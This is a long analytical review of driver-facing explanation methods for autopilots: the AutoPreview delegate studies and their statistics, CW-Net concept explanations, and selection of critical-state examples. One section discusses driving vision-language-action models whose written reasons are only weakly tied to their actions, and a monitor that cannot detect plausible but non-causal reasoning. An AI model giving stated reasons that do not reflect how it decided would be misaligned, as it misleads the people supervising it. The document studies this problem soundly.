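For the CHI abstract, Shen and colleagues recruited ten volunteers aged 18 to 30, who took part online with help from the team. The team built a two-lane loop in the CARLA simulator because CARLA's own maps include crossings, roundabouts and pedestrians that would be hard to take in during a short session. The target autopilot could only follow its lane or change lanes. The team wrote the rule that triggered a lane change and made it aggressive to produce a reasonably large effect.

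Five people, the comparison group, watched a video in which the target autopilot drove the car, and an arrow appeared on the display when the car changed lanes. The other five, the preview group, watched a car driven by a second autopilot, which kept the driving consistent from one video to the next. The team described this drive as manual, with a researcher at the controls. In these videos, the arrow meant that the target autopilot would have changed lanes at that moment. Everyone imagined being a passenger, and nobody could pause or replay the video.

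All ten participants then watched eight five-second clips and named the moment when the target was most likely to change lanes. They also rated how confident they were that their answer was within half a second of the right one. The timing error is the gap in seconds between a person's prediction and the target's actual lane change.

| | Preview group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average timing error | 1.00 s | 1.51 s |
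| Timing error weighted by confidence | 0.67 s | 1.09 s |
| Average confidence | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Would deploy the autopilot | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both groups thought the target drove aggressively, so the preview conveyed its general style about as well as direct observation did. The groups differed in how accurately they predicted when the target would make a particular lane change. Their average errors were half a second apart, which at 110 km/h is about 16 metres of travel.

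Shen and colleagues also asked the preview group how easy the delegate was to use, and reported answers from four of its five members. Two found it very easy, one easy, and one neither easy nor difficult. The team concluded that the framework is convenient, but the participants only had to watch a screen.

### Compared with guessing

An average error of 1.51 seconds is large for a five-second clip. If the true lane changes were spread evenly over the clips, someone who always answered "two and a half seconds" would be wrong by 1.25 seconds on average, and someone who picked moments at random by 1.67 seconds.

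On that assumption, the comparison group did worse than if they had always guessed the middle of the clip, and the preview group did better by only a quarter of a second. If most of the true lane changes came near the middle, always guessing the middle would work even better and might have beaten both groups. Shen and colleagues don't give the true times, so readers can't check this.

The comparison group may therefore have learned very little about timing from its three minutes, which makes it a weak baseline for judging the preview. An owner who has supervised an autopilot for a month has watched hundreds of lane changes, and the experiment doesn't show that a short preview would teach more than that experience.

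### The problem with the weighted error

The weighted error is supposed to give more importance to predictions that people were sure about. If $e_i$ is a person's error on clip $i$ and $c_i$ is their confidence, a weighted average would be

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} c_i e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{8} c_i}$$

Dividing by the total confidence means that someone who is off by one second on every clip gets a weighted error of one second, however confident they are.

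The published numbers make it doubtful that the team did this division. With it, the preview group's average would fall from 1.00 to 0.67 seconds only if confident predictions were far more accurate than hesitant ones. For example, someone with a confidence of 0.95 on half of the clips and 0.45 on the other half, an average of 0.7, would have to be off by less than 0.1 seconds on the first half and more than 1.9 seconds on the second.

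Multiplying each group's average error by its average confidence gives 0.70 and 1.21 seconds, fairly close to the reported 0.67 and 1.09. The team may have multiplied each error by the confidence and then divided by eight. If so, less confident people get lower, and so better, scores, and the preview group was the less confident one. For example, a person who is always one second out would score 1.0 if fully confident and 0.5 if half confident.

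Neither paper gives the formula, so this is only a suspicion. It's still a good reason to rely on the unweighted error, which doesn't depend on confidence.

### Two papers, possibly one experiment

Shen and colleagues' workshop paper describes almost the same study, with ten participants aged 18 to 30, three-minute videos and eight five-second clips. They say this version improves on the CHI version by showing predicted effects on the display and using the target autopilot as its own delegate instead of a separate set of engineered rules.

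The next table compares the two papers. Standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group differed, are in brackets. The statistic $t$ is the difference between the groups relative to the variation expected by chance. Hedges's $g$ is the difference in standard deviations, corrected slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. The recomputed values use the formulas in Lakens's *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (2013), which the CHI abstract cites for $g$.

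| | CHI abstract | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error, preview group | 0.67 s (0.15) | 0.67 s (0.27) |
| Weighted error, comparison group | 1.09 s (0.35) | 1.09 s (0.35) |
| $t$, as reported | 2.37 | 2.69 |
| $t$, recomputed from the rows above | 2.47 | 2.12 |
| Hedges's $g$, as reported | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Hedges's $g$, recomputed | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Confidence, preview group | 0.7 | 0.55 |
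| Confidence, comparison group | 0.8 | 0.78 |

The two papers report the same average errors, to two decimal places, for both groups. If these were separate experiments with five people in each group, the averages would match this closely by chance less than one time in a thousand, even if the true averages were the same. The papers probably share their timing data, although neither reports this. But the same five people can't have had an average confidence of both 0.7 and 0.55, so at least one figure is wrong or the team measured confidence in two different ways.

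The CHI abstract's standard deviation of 0.15 for the preview group also looks wrong. According to the workshop paper, the lowest error in that group was 0.29 seconds and the highest was 0.96. With an average of 0.67, the other three people must have averaged 0.70. Even if all three had scored exactly 0.70, the standard deviation would be 0.24, so 0.15 is too low. The workshop paper reports 0.27, which is possible with that range.

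Some of the other discrepancies have likely explanations. A $t$ of 2.69 doesn't fit the weighted errors in the workshop paper, but it nearly matches the 2.67 from the unweighted errors in the CHI abstract. The team may have copied it from the wrong analysis. The workshop paper's $g$ of 1.34 is what the formula gives before the correction for small samples.

These look like ordinary slips in two short papers. They don't change the average errors, but they do affect how convincing the result is. With the more plausible standard deviation, $t$ is 2.12, which gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the preview had no effect) of about 0.03 if the test counts only differences in favour of the preview, and about 0.07 if it counts differences in either direction. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

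It seems safest to treat the two papers as one experiment on ten people, because treating them as an original study and a successful replication would count the same timing data twice.

### How uncertain the effect is

Even if the CHI abstract's figures are all correct, the effect could be almost any size. The standard formula for the variance of Hedges's $g$, which appears for example in *Fructose-containing sugars and metabolic risk*, a medical meta-analysis, gives

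$$v = \frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2} + \frac{g^2}{2(n_1+n_2)} = \frac{10}{25} + \frac{1.41^2}{20} \approx 0.50$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.71. The approximate 95 per cent interval is therefore 1.41 plus or minus 1.39, or from about 0 to 2.8. At the bottom of this range the preview makes no difference, and at the top it makes an enormous one. With the recomputed $g$ of 1.21, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.6.

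The unweighted errors avoid the problem with the confidence weights. The difference between the groups is 0.51 seconds, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.95 seconds. Because these errors didn't pass a check for normality, Shen and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. In 21 of the 25 pairs with one person from each group, the person from the preview group was more accurate. A result at least this favourable to the preview would occur by chance in 12 of the 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five, which gives a p-value of 0.048. If the preview group had been more accurate in 20 pairs instead of 21, the p-value would have been 0.075.

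Small experiments that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect. With five people per group, the observed difference must be at least 1.18 standard deviations to reach the 0.05 level, even in a test that counts only improvements. If the preview's true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would have less than a one in five chance of a significant result, and any significant estimate would be more than twice the true effect.

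*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "winner's curse". It cites a large project that repeated published psychology studies and found an average effect of 0.197, compared with 0.403 in the originals. The simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* show the same pattern. When an experiment had a 22 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.0, the significant results averaged about 1.8. The preview may well help people, but 1.41 probably overstates how much.

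Shen and colleagues' hypothesis was also more modest than the result they report. It was that a preview teaches people "at least as accurately" as direct observation. To test that, researchers normally state in advance how much worse the preview could be and still count as equally good, such as 0.15 seconds. The team instead tested whether the preview was better. Convincing evidence that it was would also have supported the original hypothesis. But if the preview had done slightly worse, a study with five people per group couldn't have shown that the methods were equivalent.

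### What the preview group learned from

The experiment tested whether people can learn an autopilot's lane changes from arrows, without seeing the car carry them out. The figures are for the best possible delegate, because it followed the autopilot's own rule and made no copying errors.

The team also kept people from steering, because some would have explored better than others, making the comparison less clear. Shen and colleagues expect active driving to increase the benefit, but the benefit could just as easily shrink because drivers would have less attention to spare for the arrows.

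Each participant also watched a different video, in which the simulator arranged the traffic at random, so one unusual video couldn't determine a whole group's result. But with only five videos per group, one group could by chance have seen more lane changes, or clearer ones, and Shen and colleagues don't report how many arrows each person saw.

The number of arrows may explain much of the difference between the groups. If the car in the preview videos often stayed behind slower traffic, the delegate would have signalled the same lane change repeatedly, and the preview group could have seen many more examples in the same three minutes.

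Both this explanation and Shen and colleagues' own, that people learned from rare but revealing situations, would support using a preview. But if the number of examples matters most, a company could get the same benefit without a delegate by showing people a longer video of the autopilot.

Both groups learned from a recording on a screen, which is much closer to offline study than to the drive to work that Shen and colleagues have in mind. The experiment also didn't test the supposed danger of learning by direct use, which is the main argument for a preview, because watching a video of an autopilot is as safe as watching a video of a delegate.

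### Refusing an aggressive autopilot

All five people in the preview group decided against deploying the target, compared with three of the five in the comparison group. Shen and colleagues treat this as a weakness, connect it with the preview group's lower confidence, and conclude that the arrows alone aren't enough to give people confidence in the autopilot.

The difference in decisions may be due to chance. Two of the ten people would have deployed the target. If the preview had no effect on anyone's decision, both would still end up in the comparison group 22 per cent of the time.

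If the difference is real, it may mean the preview worked. The team deliberately made the target aggressive, and both groups recognised this. Turning down an aggressive autopilot is a good decision for someone who dislikes aggressive driving, and a preview should help people make it. The choices of the two people who would have deployed the target then need explaining as much as those of the five who wouldn't. The two may enjoy that style of driving, or they may not have understood how the car would behave.

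The confidence ratings measured how sure people were of their own predictions, so they don't support the team's reading either. A person can be unsure exactly when a car will change lanes and still trust it to do so safely.

The preview group also seems to have had a more realistic view of its own ability, which is useful for someone who has to supervise a car. If each group's errors were spread evenly between zero and twice that group's average, about a quarter of the preview group's predictions would have been within half a second of the right answer, compared with about a sixth of the comparison group's. The preview group's confidence was 0.7 or 0.55, depending on the paper, and the comparison group's was about 0.8. If these ratings are read as probabilities, both groups were much too confident, but the comparison group was further off.

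Alternatively, the preview might make any autopilot look bad. The arrows contradicted what the car was doing, and repeated announcements could have made the target autopilot seem restless. The experiment can't distinguish this from good judgement because it had only one autopilot. Adding a second, gentler autopilot would show whether people with a preview rejected only the aggressive one, which would be good judgement, or rejected both because the preview itself put them off.

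### Work since 2021

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment or the active-driving study that the team planned. The nearest later work is *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023), by two members of the AutoPreview group and a colleague. In that study, 40 people compared robots that had to cross a crowd without touching anyone. The paper does not repeat or cite the earlier experiment.

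The robots ran versions of the same neural network saved at three stages of its training, so the researchers knew which robot was best. Each short clip showed two robots facing the same crowd. In some clips, the crowd moved at random. For the others, a search algorithm looked for crowd movements that made the two robots act as differently as possible and end up in different places.

People identified the better robot in 114 of 120 judgements (95 per cent) with the selected clips and in 65 of 120 (54 per cent) with the random ones, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they ranked all three robots, 65 per cent got the order right with selected clips and 30 per cent with random ones, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing.

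This is some support for the idea that revealing situations teach people more than typical ones. The support is indirect because people had to say which robot was better, while a driver has to predict what one particular system will do next. The work is also in tension with AutoPreview's case against offline study, since people learned a lot from a few well-chosen clips. An owner on an ordinary commute would see situations closer to those in the random clips.

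*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) went further towards real driving than the AutoPreview experiments by testing explanations in a real car. But those explanations came from the driving system itself rather than from a delegate.

### A stronger test

A better experiment would put people in a driving simulator with a wheel and pedals and divide them into three groups. The first would drive by hand while a delegate announced what the target would do. The second would read the release notes, as owners can do now, and then drive by hand for the same time without announcements. The third would supervise the target itself. Half of each group would have an aggressive target and half a gentle one.

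The delegate should be a trained copy of the target, and the team should publish the delegate's error rate for each manoeuvre, measured on drives by people outside the study. Some drivers could see the target's exact decisions instead, which would show how much difference the copying errors make. Measuring these errors matters most for takeover requests, where false alerts can outnumber true ones.

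The prediction test also needs harder clips. In the original, every question asked when the target would change lanes, so participants could not wrongly predict a lane change that never came. A new test should include clips in which the target changes lanes, requests a takeover or fails to brake for a stopped car, as well as clips in which it does none of these. The researchers could then count missed events and false predictions separately.

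Good predictions are useful only if they help people supervise the car, so every participant should then supervise a drive with the target autopilot in control. As in Victor and colleagues' method, the car would behave well for half an hour and then fail to brake for a stationary vehicle. The main result would be whether the driver steers or brakes in time.

Researchers have already done related work without a delegate. The AAA Foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023) describes a simulator study of how drivers' understanding changes over time as they meet different amounts and types of "edge cases", situations the system can't handle. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* examines how the quality of drivers' understanding relates to their performance in such situations. A test of AutoPreview could borrow from both by including edge cases in the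 preview and the final drive.

The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Lakens gives 80 per cent as the generally accepted minimum for power, the chance of detecting an effect that is really there. For that power, with a test that counts differences in either direction, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} + 1$$

where $d$ is the true effect in standard deviations. The times in the table assume that people's errors vary as much as the unweighted errors in the CHI abstract, with a standard deviation of about 0.30 seconds.

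| True effect, $d$ | Improvement in timing error | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 0.42 s | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 s | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 s | 64 |
| 0.35 | 0.11 s | about 130 |

It would be a mistake to plan a study around the effect size of 1.41 in the CHI abstract and recruit nine people per group. Altoè and colleagues advise against basing a sample size on one noisy pilot study, and suggest 0.35 as a reasonable average effect in psychology when there is no better estimate. An effect of 0.5 seems a sensible target for a preview. It corresponds to less than five metres of road at 110 km/h, and a smaller improvement probably wouldn't matter to a driver.

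Testing the surprise event requires many more drivers, because each can be surprised only once and either crashes or doesn't. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, 28 per cent of drivers crashed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a preview that halved this to 14 per cent, a team would need about 130 drivers in each group, or nearly 400 for all three. A team with less money could stage the surprise only for the preview and release-notes groups, since owners choose between those two options when an update arrives.

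## Explanations taken from inside the driving system

A delegate copies an autopilot's decisions from outside, so it can show that the car would brake here but not why. The driver has to guess the reason, and a wrong guess leads to wrong predictions later. Someone who mistakenly thinks the car braked for a traffic cone will expect it to brake for the next cone too.

The alternative is to build reasons that people can read into the driving system. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a driverless taxi developer, did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). With CW-Net, the car chooses its path based on a short list of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and a display shows the driver which ones are active. Eoin Kenny and his co-authors describe it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which Nature published in its final form in September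 2026.

### How CW-Net chooses a path

The planner is the part of the software that decides where the car goes. Motional's planner takes a description of the vehicles, people and lanes around the car and generates 146 candidate trajectories, or possible paths. An encoder turns each candidate, together with the scene, into a string of numbers that no person could interpret. A final "reward layer" converts those numbers into a single score, and paths that more closely resemble human driving score higher. The car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving.

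Kenny and colleagues removed the reward layer and put two new parts in its place. A concept classifier gives each candidate a value for each concept, and a new reward layer turns those values into a score. The car then chooses

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k\}} R'\big(C(E(h,\tau))\big)$$

Here $h$ is the encoded scene, $\tau$ is one of the $k = 146$ candidates, $E$ is the encoder, $C$ is the concept classifier and $R'$ is the new reward layer. "Arg max" means the candidate with the highest score.

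The team trained only $C$ and $R'$ and kept the rest of the network frozen. They trained $C$ to recognise the concepts using labelled scenes. A scene counted as "close to another vehicle", for example, if one was within three metres. They trained $R'$ to pick the same path as the original planner.

In the nuPlan simulator, the new planner's results differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent on every measure. But the original was not especially good, avoiding collisions in only 81 per cent of cases when it started from a standstill. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls it an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", so the results don't show that a concept layer could be added to a planner good enough to sell without making it perform worse.

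### What "causally faithful" guarantees

Many explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate model generates a possible reason for a decision the system has already made some other way. Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the new reward layer receives only the concept values, so those values directly determine the path. Kenny argues in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that this provides "certain guarantees around the explanations".

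The guarantee applies to the concepts' values, not to the names the driver reads. On data held back from training, the classifier averaged 23 per cent precision and 77 per cent recall. Suppose the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had those scores, and there was a stopped vehicle ahead at 100 moments. The classifier would flag 77 of them, but it would also flag about 258 moments when there was no stopped vehicle ahead.

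The scores varied a lot between concepts. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, "slow" reached 0.82 and "close to cyclist" was near zero. Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly recognised concept can be particularly useful because it may reveal something the planner never learned. This can help an engineer who has time to investigate, but a driver who sees a wrong concept on the display cannot quickly tell whether it is about to affect the car.

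Most of the planner's false readings must leave the driving more or less unchanged. If every false "stopped vehicle" made the car brake, a planner with this many false readings would hardly have matched the original so closely.

The concept values probably also carry information that their names don't convey. One version of CW-Net has eight concepts: three for direction, two for speed, and three that are either present or absent. If the values were simply yes or no, there would be $3 \times 2 \times 2^3 = 48$ possible combinations, so the 146 candidate paths would fall into at most 48 groups, and the reward layer would have to give every path in a group the same score. To choose between such paths as the original planner did, the layer has to use small differences in the values, such as 0.71 rather than 0.74 for "left", which the concept's name doesn't explain.

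The display also shows the concept values of the winning path only, while the choice depends on how that path compares with the others. If the reward layer were a simple weighted sum, the difference between the scores of two paths would be

$$r'_i - r'_j = \sum_m w_m\,(c_{i,m} - c_{j,m})$$

where $c_{i,m}$ is the value of concept $m$ for path $i$, and $w_m$ is its weight. A concept at 95 per cent for both paths would contribute nothing to the choice between them, even though it might be the highest number on the display. CW-Net's reward layer is a small neural network, so such a concept could still matter by changing the effect of others. But a high percentage doesn't show that the concept decided anything.

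*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) tries to measure how much of a model's output depends on the concepts that are active. It proposes a design, CCW-Net, in which absent concepts contribute nothing to the output. In an aircraft-control task, 94.5 per cent of the effect on the output went through active concepts, compared with 50.0 per cent for earlier work. On a set of bird photographs, the figures were 91.3 per cent and 41.6 per cent, although the two models recognised the concepts about equally well. Better precision would therefore make CW-Net's display more accurate about the road, but it would not prove that the active concepts account for the decision. The test closest to real driving used a racing game.

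### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a real car on a private track. A professional safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by an engineer and a researcher, and the dashboard showed each concept as a percentage. When the car did something odd, which the team hadn't planned, they recorded what the driver thought at the time and after considering the display.

In one place, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them and switched the software back on, the value fell and the car drove off. This fits the explanation well, but the test used an alternative version of CW-Net in which the concept classifier works alongside the original reward layer and the planner doesn't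 use the concepts. The case is therefore evidence that a post hoc explanation can be useful.

Elsewhere, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in the concept. This is the best of the three cases because the planner used the concept and the driver's belief led to a prediction that was wrong. The test rules out the cone as the cause, but it can't show what in the scene made the planner react as if there were a stopped vehicle.

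In the last case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching the software on at lower speeds. A separate emergency system had stopped the car. The team later found that nobody had set up the planner to receive information about cyclists, and that it had chosen paths that would have hit this one.

MIT News credits CW-Net's explanations with revealing this fault, but according to the Nature paper, finding it took an analysis after the tests. During the tests, the driver saw only a number that stayed low when it should have risen, which could equally have meant that the display was broken. The driver was still right to be more careful, since slowing down makes sense when either the display or the planner may be faulty.

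All of this learning happened while the software was driving on a closed track, with a professional ready to take over. An ordinary owner would have to supervise the car before understanding it, which is the problem that led Shen and colleagues to propose a delegate.

### Whether the explanations improve predictions

The team then showed recordings of the three cases to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something in the scene changed, and answered again after seeing the same video with CW-Net's explanations. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved on the question about reasons. People whose beliefs improved also tended to make better predictions.

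These results are less impressive than they look. Participants had only two reasons to choose from, and the explanation came close to naming one of them. Greater confidence in a right answer also counted as an improvement. No participants answered twice without seeing the explanations, so part of the change may have come from watching the video again.

In a larger study, 51 people watched 12 videos with CW-Net's concepts, and a control group of 48 watched the same videos with the car's speed and steering instead. The team had excluded one other participant for inattention. Half of the videos showed surprising behaviour. After each video, the screen went dark and participants answered six yes-or-no questions: four on what information the car was using, one on why it was acting as it did, and one on what it would do if the situation changed.

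The table gives the effect of the explanations in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The intervals for ordinary events were calculated for this report with a standard formula that reproduces the published intervals for surprising events.

| Questions about | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| What information the car uses | 1.29 (0.86 to 1.72) | 0.09 (−0.31 to 0.48) |
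| Why it acts as it does | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.41) | −0.51 (−0.91 to −0.11) |
| What it would do next in a changed situation | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.01) | −0.14 (−0.54 to 0.25) |

The last row matters most to a driver. Its effect of 0.61 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the explanations would predict better than a randomly chosen person from the control group about two times in three. This is much firmer evidence than the AutoPreview experiment provides. The effect in the first row is bigger but less interesting, because the display more or less gave people the answers.

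Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no significant harm in ordinary events, but I'm less sure. People who saw the explanations were worse at saying why the car had done something ordinary, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. The p-value is about 0.012, which is not significant only because a correction for six comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.008. The correction is a sensible guard against false discoveries, but it also makes possible harm easier to miss. Most driving is ordinary, so a display that makes ordinary behaviour harder to understand would have a real drawback.

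The videos came from public roads in Las Vegas, where the safety driver drove by hand for several hours because the planner was too experimental to control the car. CW-Net ran in the background. The team then picked out moments when the human drove as the planner had in the surprising cases on the track. The concepts on the screen can't have caused the braking in these videos, because a person was pressing the pedal. The study therefore shows that people can use such a display to reason about a car, but it provides no evidence of causal faithfulness.

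### Driving models that write down their reasons

CW-Net can only use concepts that somebody has chosen and labelled. Vision-language-action models avoid this limit by writing a reason in ordinary sentences before they plan a path. Alpamayo-R1, for example, might write that it is moving left because a stopped lorry is blocking the right side of the road, and then plan a path that moves left. A driver would naturally assume that the sentence explains the path.

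Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that assumption on four such models. They kept the camera images the same but changed what the model had written, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and then let it plan a path from the altered text. A model might also react to a harmless change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

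$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

In scene $s$, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path after an edit that changes the meaning, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after a paraphrase. $D$ measures how far apart two paths are. If an edit that reversed the decision moved the path by 50 centimetres and a paraphrase moved it by 40, only 10 centimetres would be due to the meaning.

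In all four models, changing the meaning of the text had a small effect compared with blanking out the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes the whole scene, so a shift that is small by comparison could still matter when the car is passing a lorry. But if the text governed the path, reversing the decision in the text should often reverse the manoeuvre.

In 425 cases across three of the models, Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase objects that the models had given as reasons, such as a pedestrian. They then reran the models to see whether the reason and the path changed together. From the two kinds of test, they conclude that the written reasons are only weakly connected to the driving.

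In a vision-language-action model, the path may be only weakly linked to the text. The part that plans the path typically has access to the images as well as the text, so training doesn't force it to rely on the text. One of the four models passes its planner an internal code instead of the written words, which makes a weak link even less surprising. In CW-Net's main version, by contrast, information about the scene can reach the final choice only through the concept values.

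Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. On 200 samples, they compared two versions of Alpamayo, one of them trained further to drive better. The extra training often brought the path closer to an expert's even when the written reason stayed the same or got worse. This is weaker evidence than results from editing the text, because it shows only that the driving and the written reasons can improve separately, and because an annotator judged the reasons from their own reading of each scene.

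The same team trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check written reasons for consistency. It checks five links:

- the scene and the description of it
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the chosen manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

All five have to hold. If each held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 77 per cent of explanations would pass.

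Even an explanation that passes a consistency check may not give the real reason for the car's behaviour. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful explanation must be consistent, assuming perfect checks, but they point out that a consistent explanation need not be faithful. A model could work out its path directly from the images and write a reason that happens to fit. Zheng and colleagues achieved a 98.8 per cent match between stated manoeuvre and path, which helps a driver who wants to know what the car is about to do but doesn't show why the car does it.

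By the team's own measure, using Pinocchio's scores as a reward in training improved faithfulness by 4 per cent over the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions. It also made the model 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model to rare situations created by editing images. One such edit removes a fallen tree from the car's lane, after which the car should no longer change lanes. This second result is more encouraging because it comes from testing what the model does when the supposed reason disappears.

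Another approach is to compare the car's written reasoning with its planned path while it drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a monitor that does this. The comparison is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as "the parked van", while the path is a list of coordinates. A working monitor could warn a driver when the written reasoning is to yield but the planned path is to carry on. It would not detect reasoning that matches the path but had no influence on it.

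### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the car drives well. Suppose the car slows at a crossing because the car in front did, but the display gives a pedestrian as the reason. The driver now has what looks like proof that the software responds to pedestrians, and may wait for it to brake at the next crossing, where there is a pedestrian but no car in front. Without an explanation, the driver would have had less reason to expect the car to brake.

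The opposite mistake leads to too little trust. In Lees and Lee's simulator study, collision alarms with no visible cause reduced drivers' trust. A display that often shows "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road resembles those alarms. If most of these readings don't affect how the car drives, the driver may stop using software that was driving properly, or may learn to ignore the display and then miss the reading that comes just before the car brakes unnecessarily.

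Written reasons tend to sound plausible, so a driver will often accept a wrong one. A concept percentage that contradicts the view through the windscreen gives the driver a reason to doubt it. I think plausible errors are more dangerous for someone who has to supervise the car.

### Compared with a delegate

On the test track, the car as a whole did stop for the cyclist, so a delegate that copied it perfectly would announce "stop" every time. The driver would conclude that the software handles cyclists well and would have no way to find out that only the emergency brake was preventing a crash. A perfect delegate would also announce "stop" beside the cone, and the driver would still blame the cone.

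A concept display doesn't name a manoeuvre as a delegate does, so a driver has to learn what the car does at each reading. In preparing the Las Vegas videos, Kenny and colleagues treated "approaching stopped vehicle" as active above 50 per cent, but "close to another vehicle" only above 94 per cent. A reading of 90 per cent for the second therefore counted as inactive, though most people would take it as a strong sign that the car was about to stop for a nearby vehicle.

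A concept layer also requires much more access to the driving system than a delegate does. The team needed the planner's internal numbers, its training data, and concept labels for all of that data, so in practice the carmaker has to build the layer. A regulator or a motoring organisation could in principle make a delegate from its own test drives, if it could record the autopilot's inputs and outputs.

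Delegates are also easier to use across brands than concept-based explanations. All cars perform much the same manoeuvres, but each company would choose its own concepts. Even CW-Net's two versions, which have eight and ten concepts, share only three.

A delegate is safer than a concept display in a car that is driving itself. The Las Vegas drives suggest a way to avoid the display's disadvantage, because CW-Net ran there while a person drove. An owner whose car could run the new software in the background might see "the new software would stop here" and "approaching stopped vehicle" at the same time. If the road ahead were empty, the owner, who would still be driving, would know that the software would have braked for no reason.

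## Learning from selected examples, tutorials and demonstration drives

A delegate and a concept display both depend on what happens on the road that day. If no stopped car appears during the preview, the owner won't learn how the new software responds to one. A company with thousands of hours of recordings could instead pick the most instructive moments and show them to the owner beforehand. It could also teach the owner with a manual, a tutorial, simulator practice or a demonstration drive.

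Drivers taught by these methods don't have to read messages in traffic. The benefits are hard to compare, because some researchers tested what people knew, while others tested whether people could predict the system, how far they trusted it or how they drove. A gain on one of these measures often came without a gain on another.

### Situations where the choice of action matters

Most moments of a drive teach a viewer very little. On an empty motorway, for example, it hardly matters whether the car slows slightly or moves a little to the left. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use the term "critical state" for a situation where the choice of action matters a great deal, such as when the car in front brakes hard. They propose showing people what a system does in its critical states before they decide whether to use it and when to take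 control from it.

Their method works on systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. Such a system often learns an action value, $Q(s,a)$. This is the total future reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. A situation is critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

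where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $t$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. The left side is the amount the system would lose, on average, by picking an action at random instead of taking the best one.

Here is an example with invented action values for a car that has four possible actions.

| Situation | Keep speed | Brake | Change left | Change right | Best minus average |
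|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10 | 9 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Car ahead brakes hard, left lane clear | −20 | 8 | 7 | −15 | 13 |
| Car ahead brakes hard, cars on both sides | −20 | 8 | −20 | −20 | 21 |

With a threshold of 10, the company would leave out the empty road and show the owner both of the others.

Some driving systems give a probability for each action but no action values. For these, Huang and colleagues measure how undecided the system is, using the entropy of the probabilities:

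$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

If all four actions are equally likely, the entropy $H$ is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, $H$ is 0.17, and the situation counts as critical because one action is much more likely than the rest. This method works only if training rewarded the system for acting randomly when the choice didn't matter, as it did for Huang and colleagues' system. Many systems give one action a very high probability all the time, so every moment would look critical. Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable in practice.

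In the main test, 60 people recruited online judged two policies that steered a car past slower traffic in a simple simulator. The better policy crashed once in 700 time steps on average and the worse one once in 640. The worse policy also failed in a few simple situations that the better one handled. To choose examples, the team ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical tenth. They sorted these into ten groups of similar situations and took the most critical one from each. A third of the participants saw these ten examples, a third saw ten random moments, and a third watched the policy drive for one minute.

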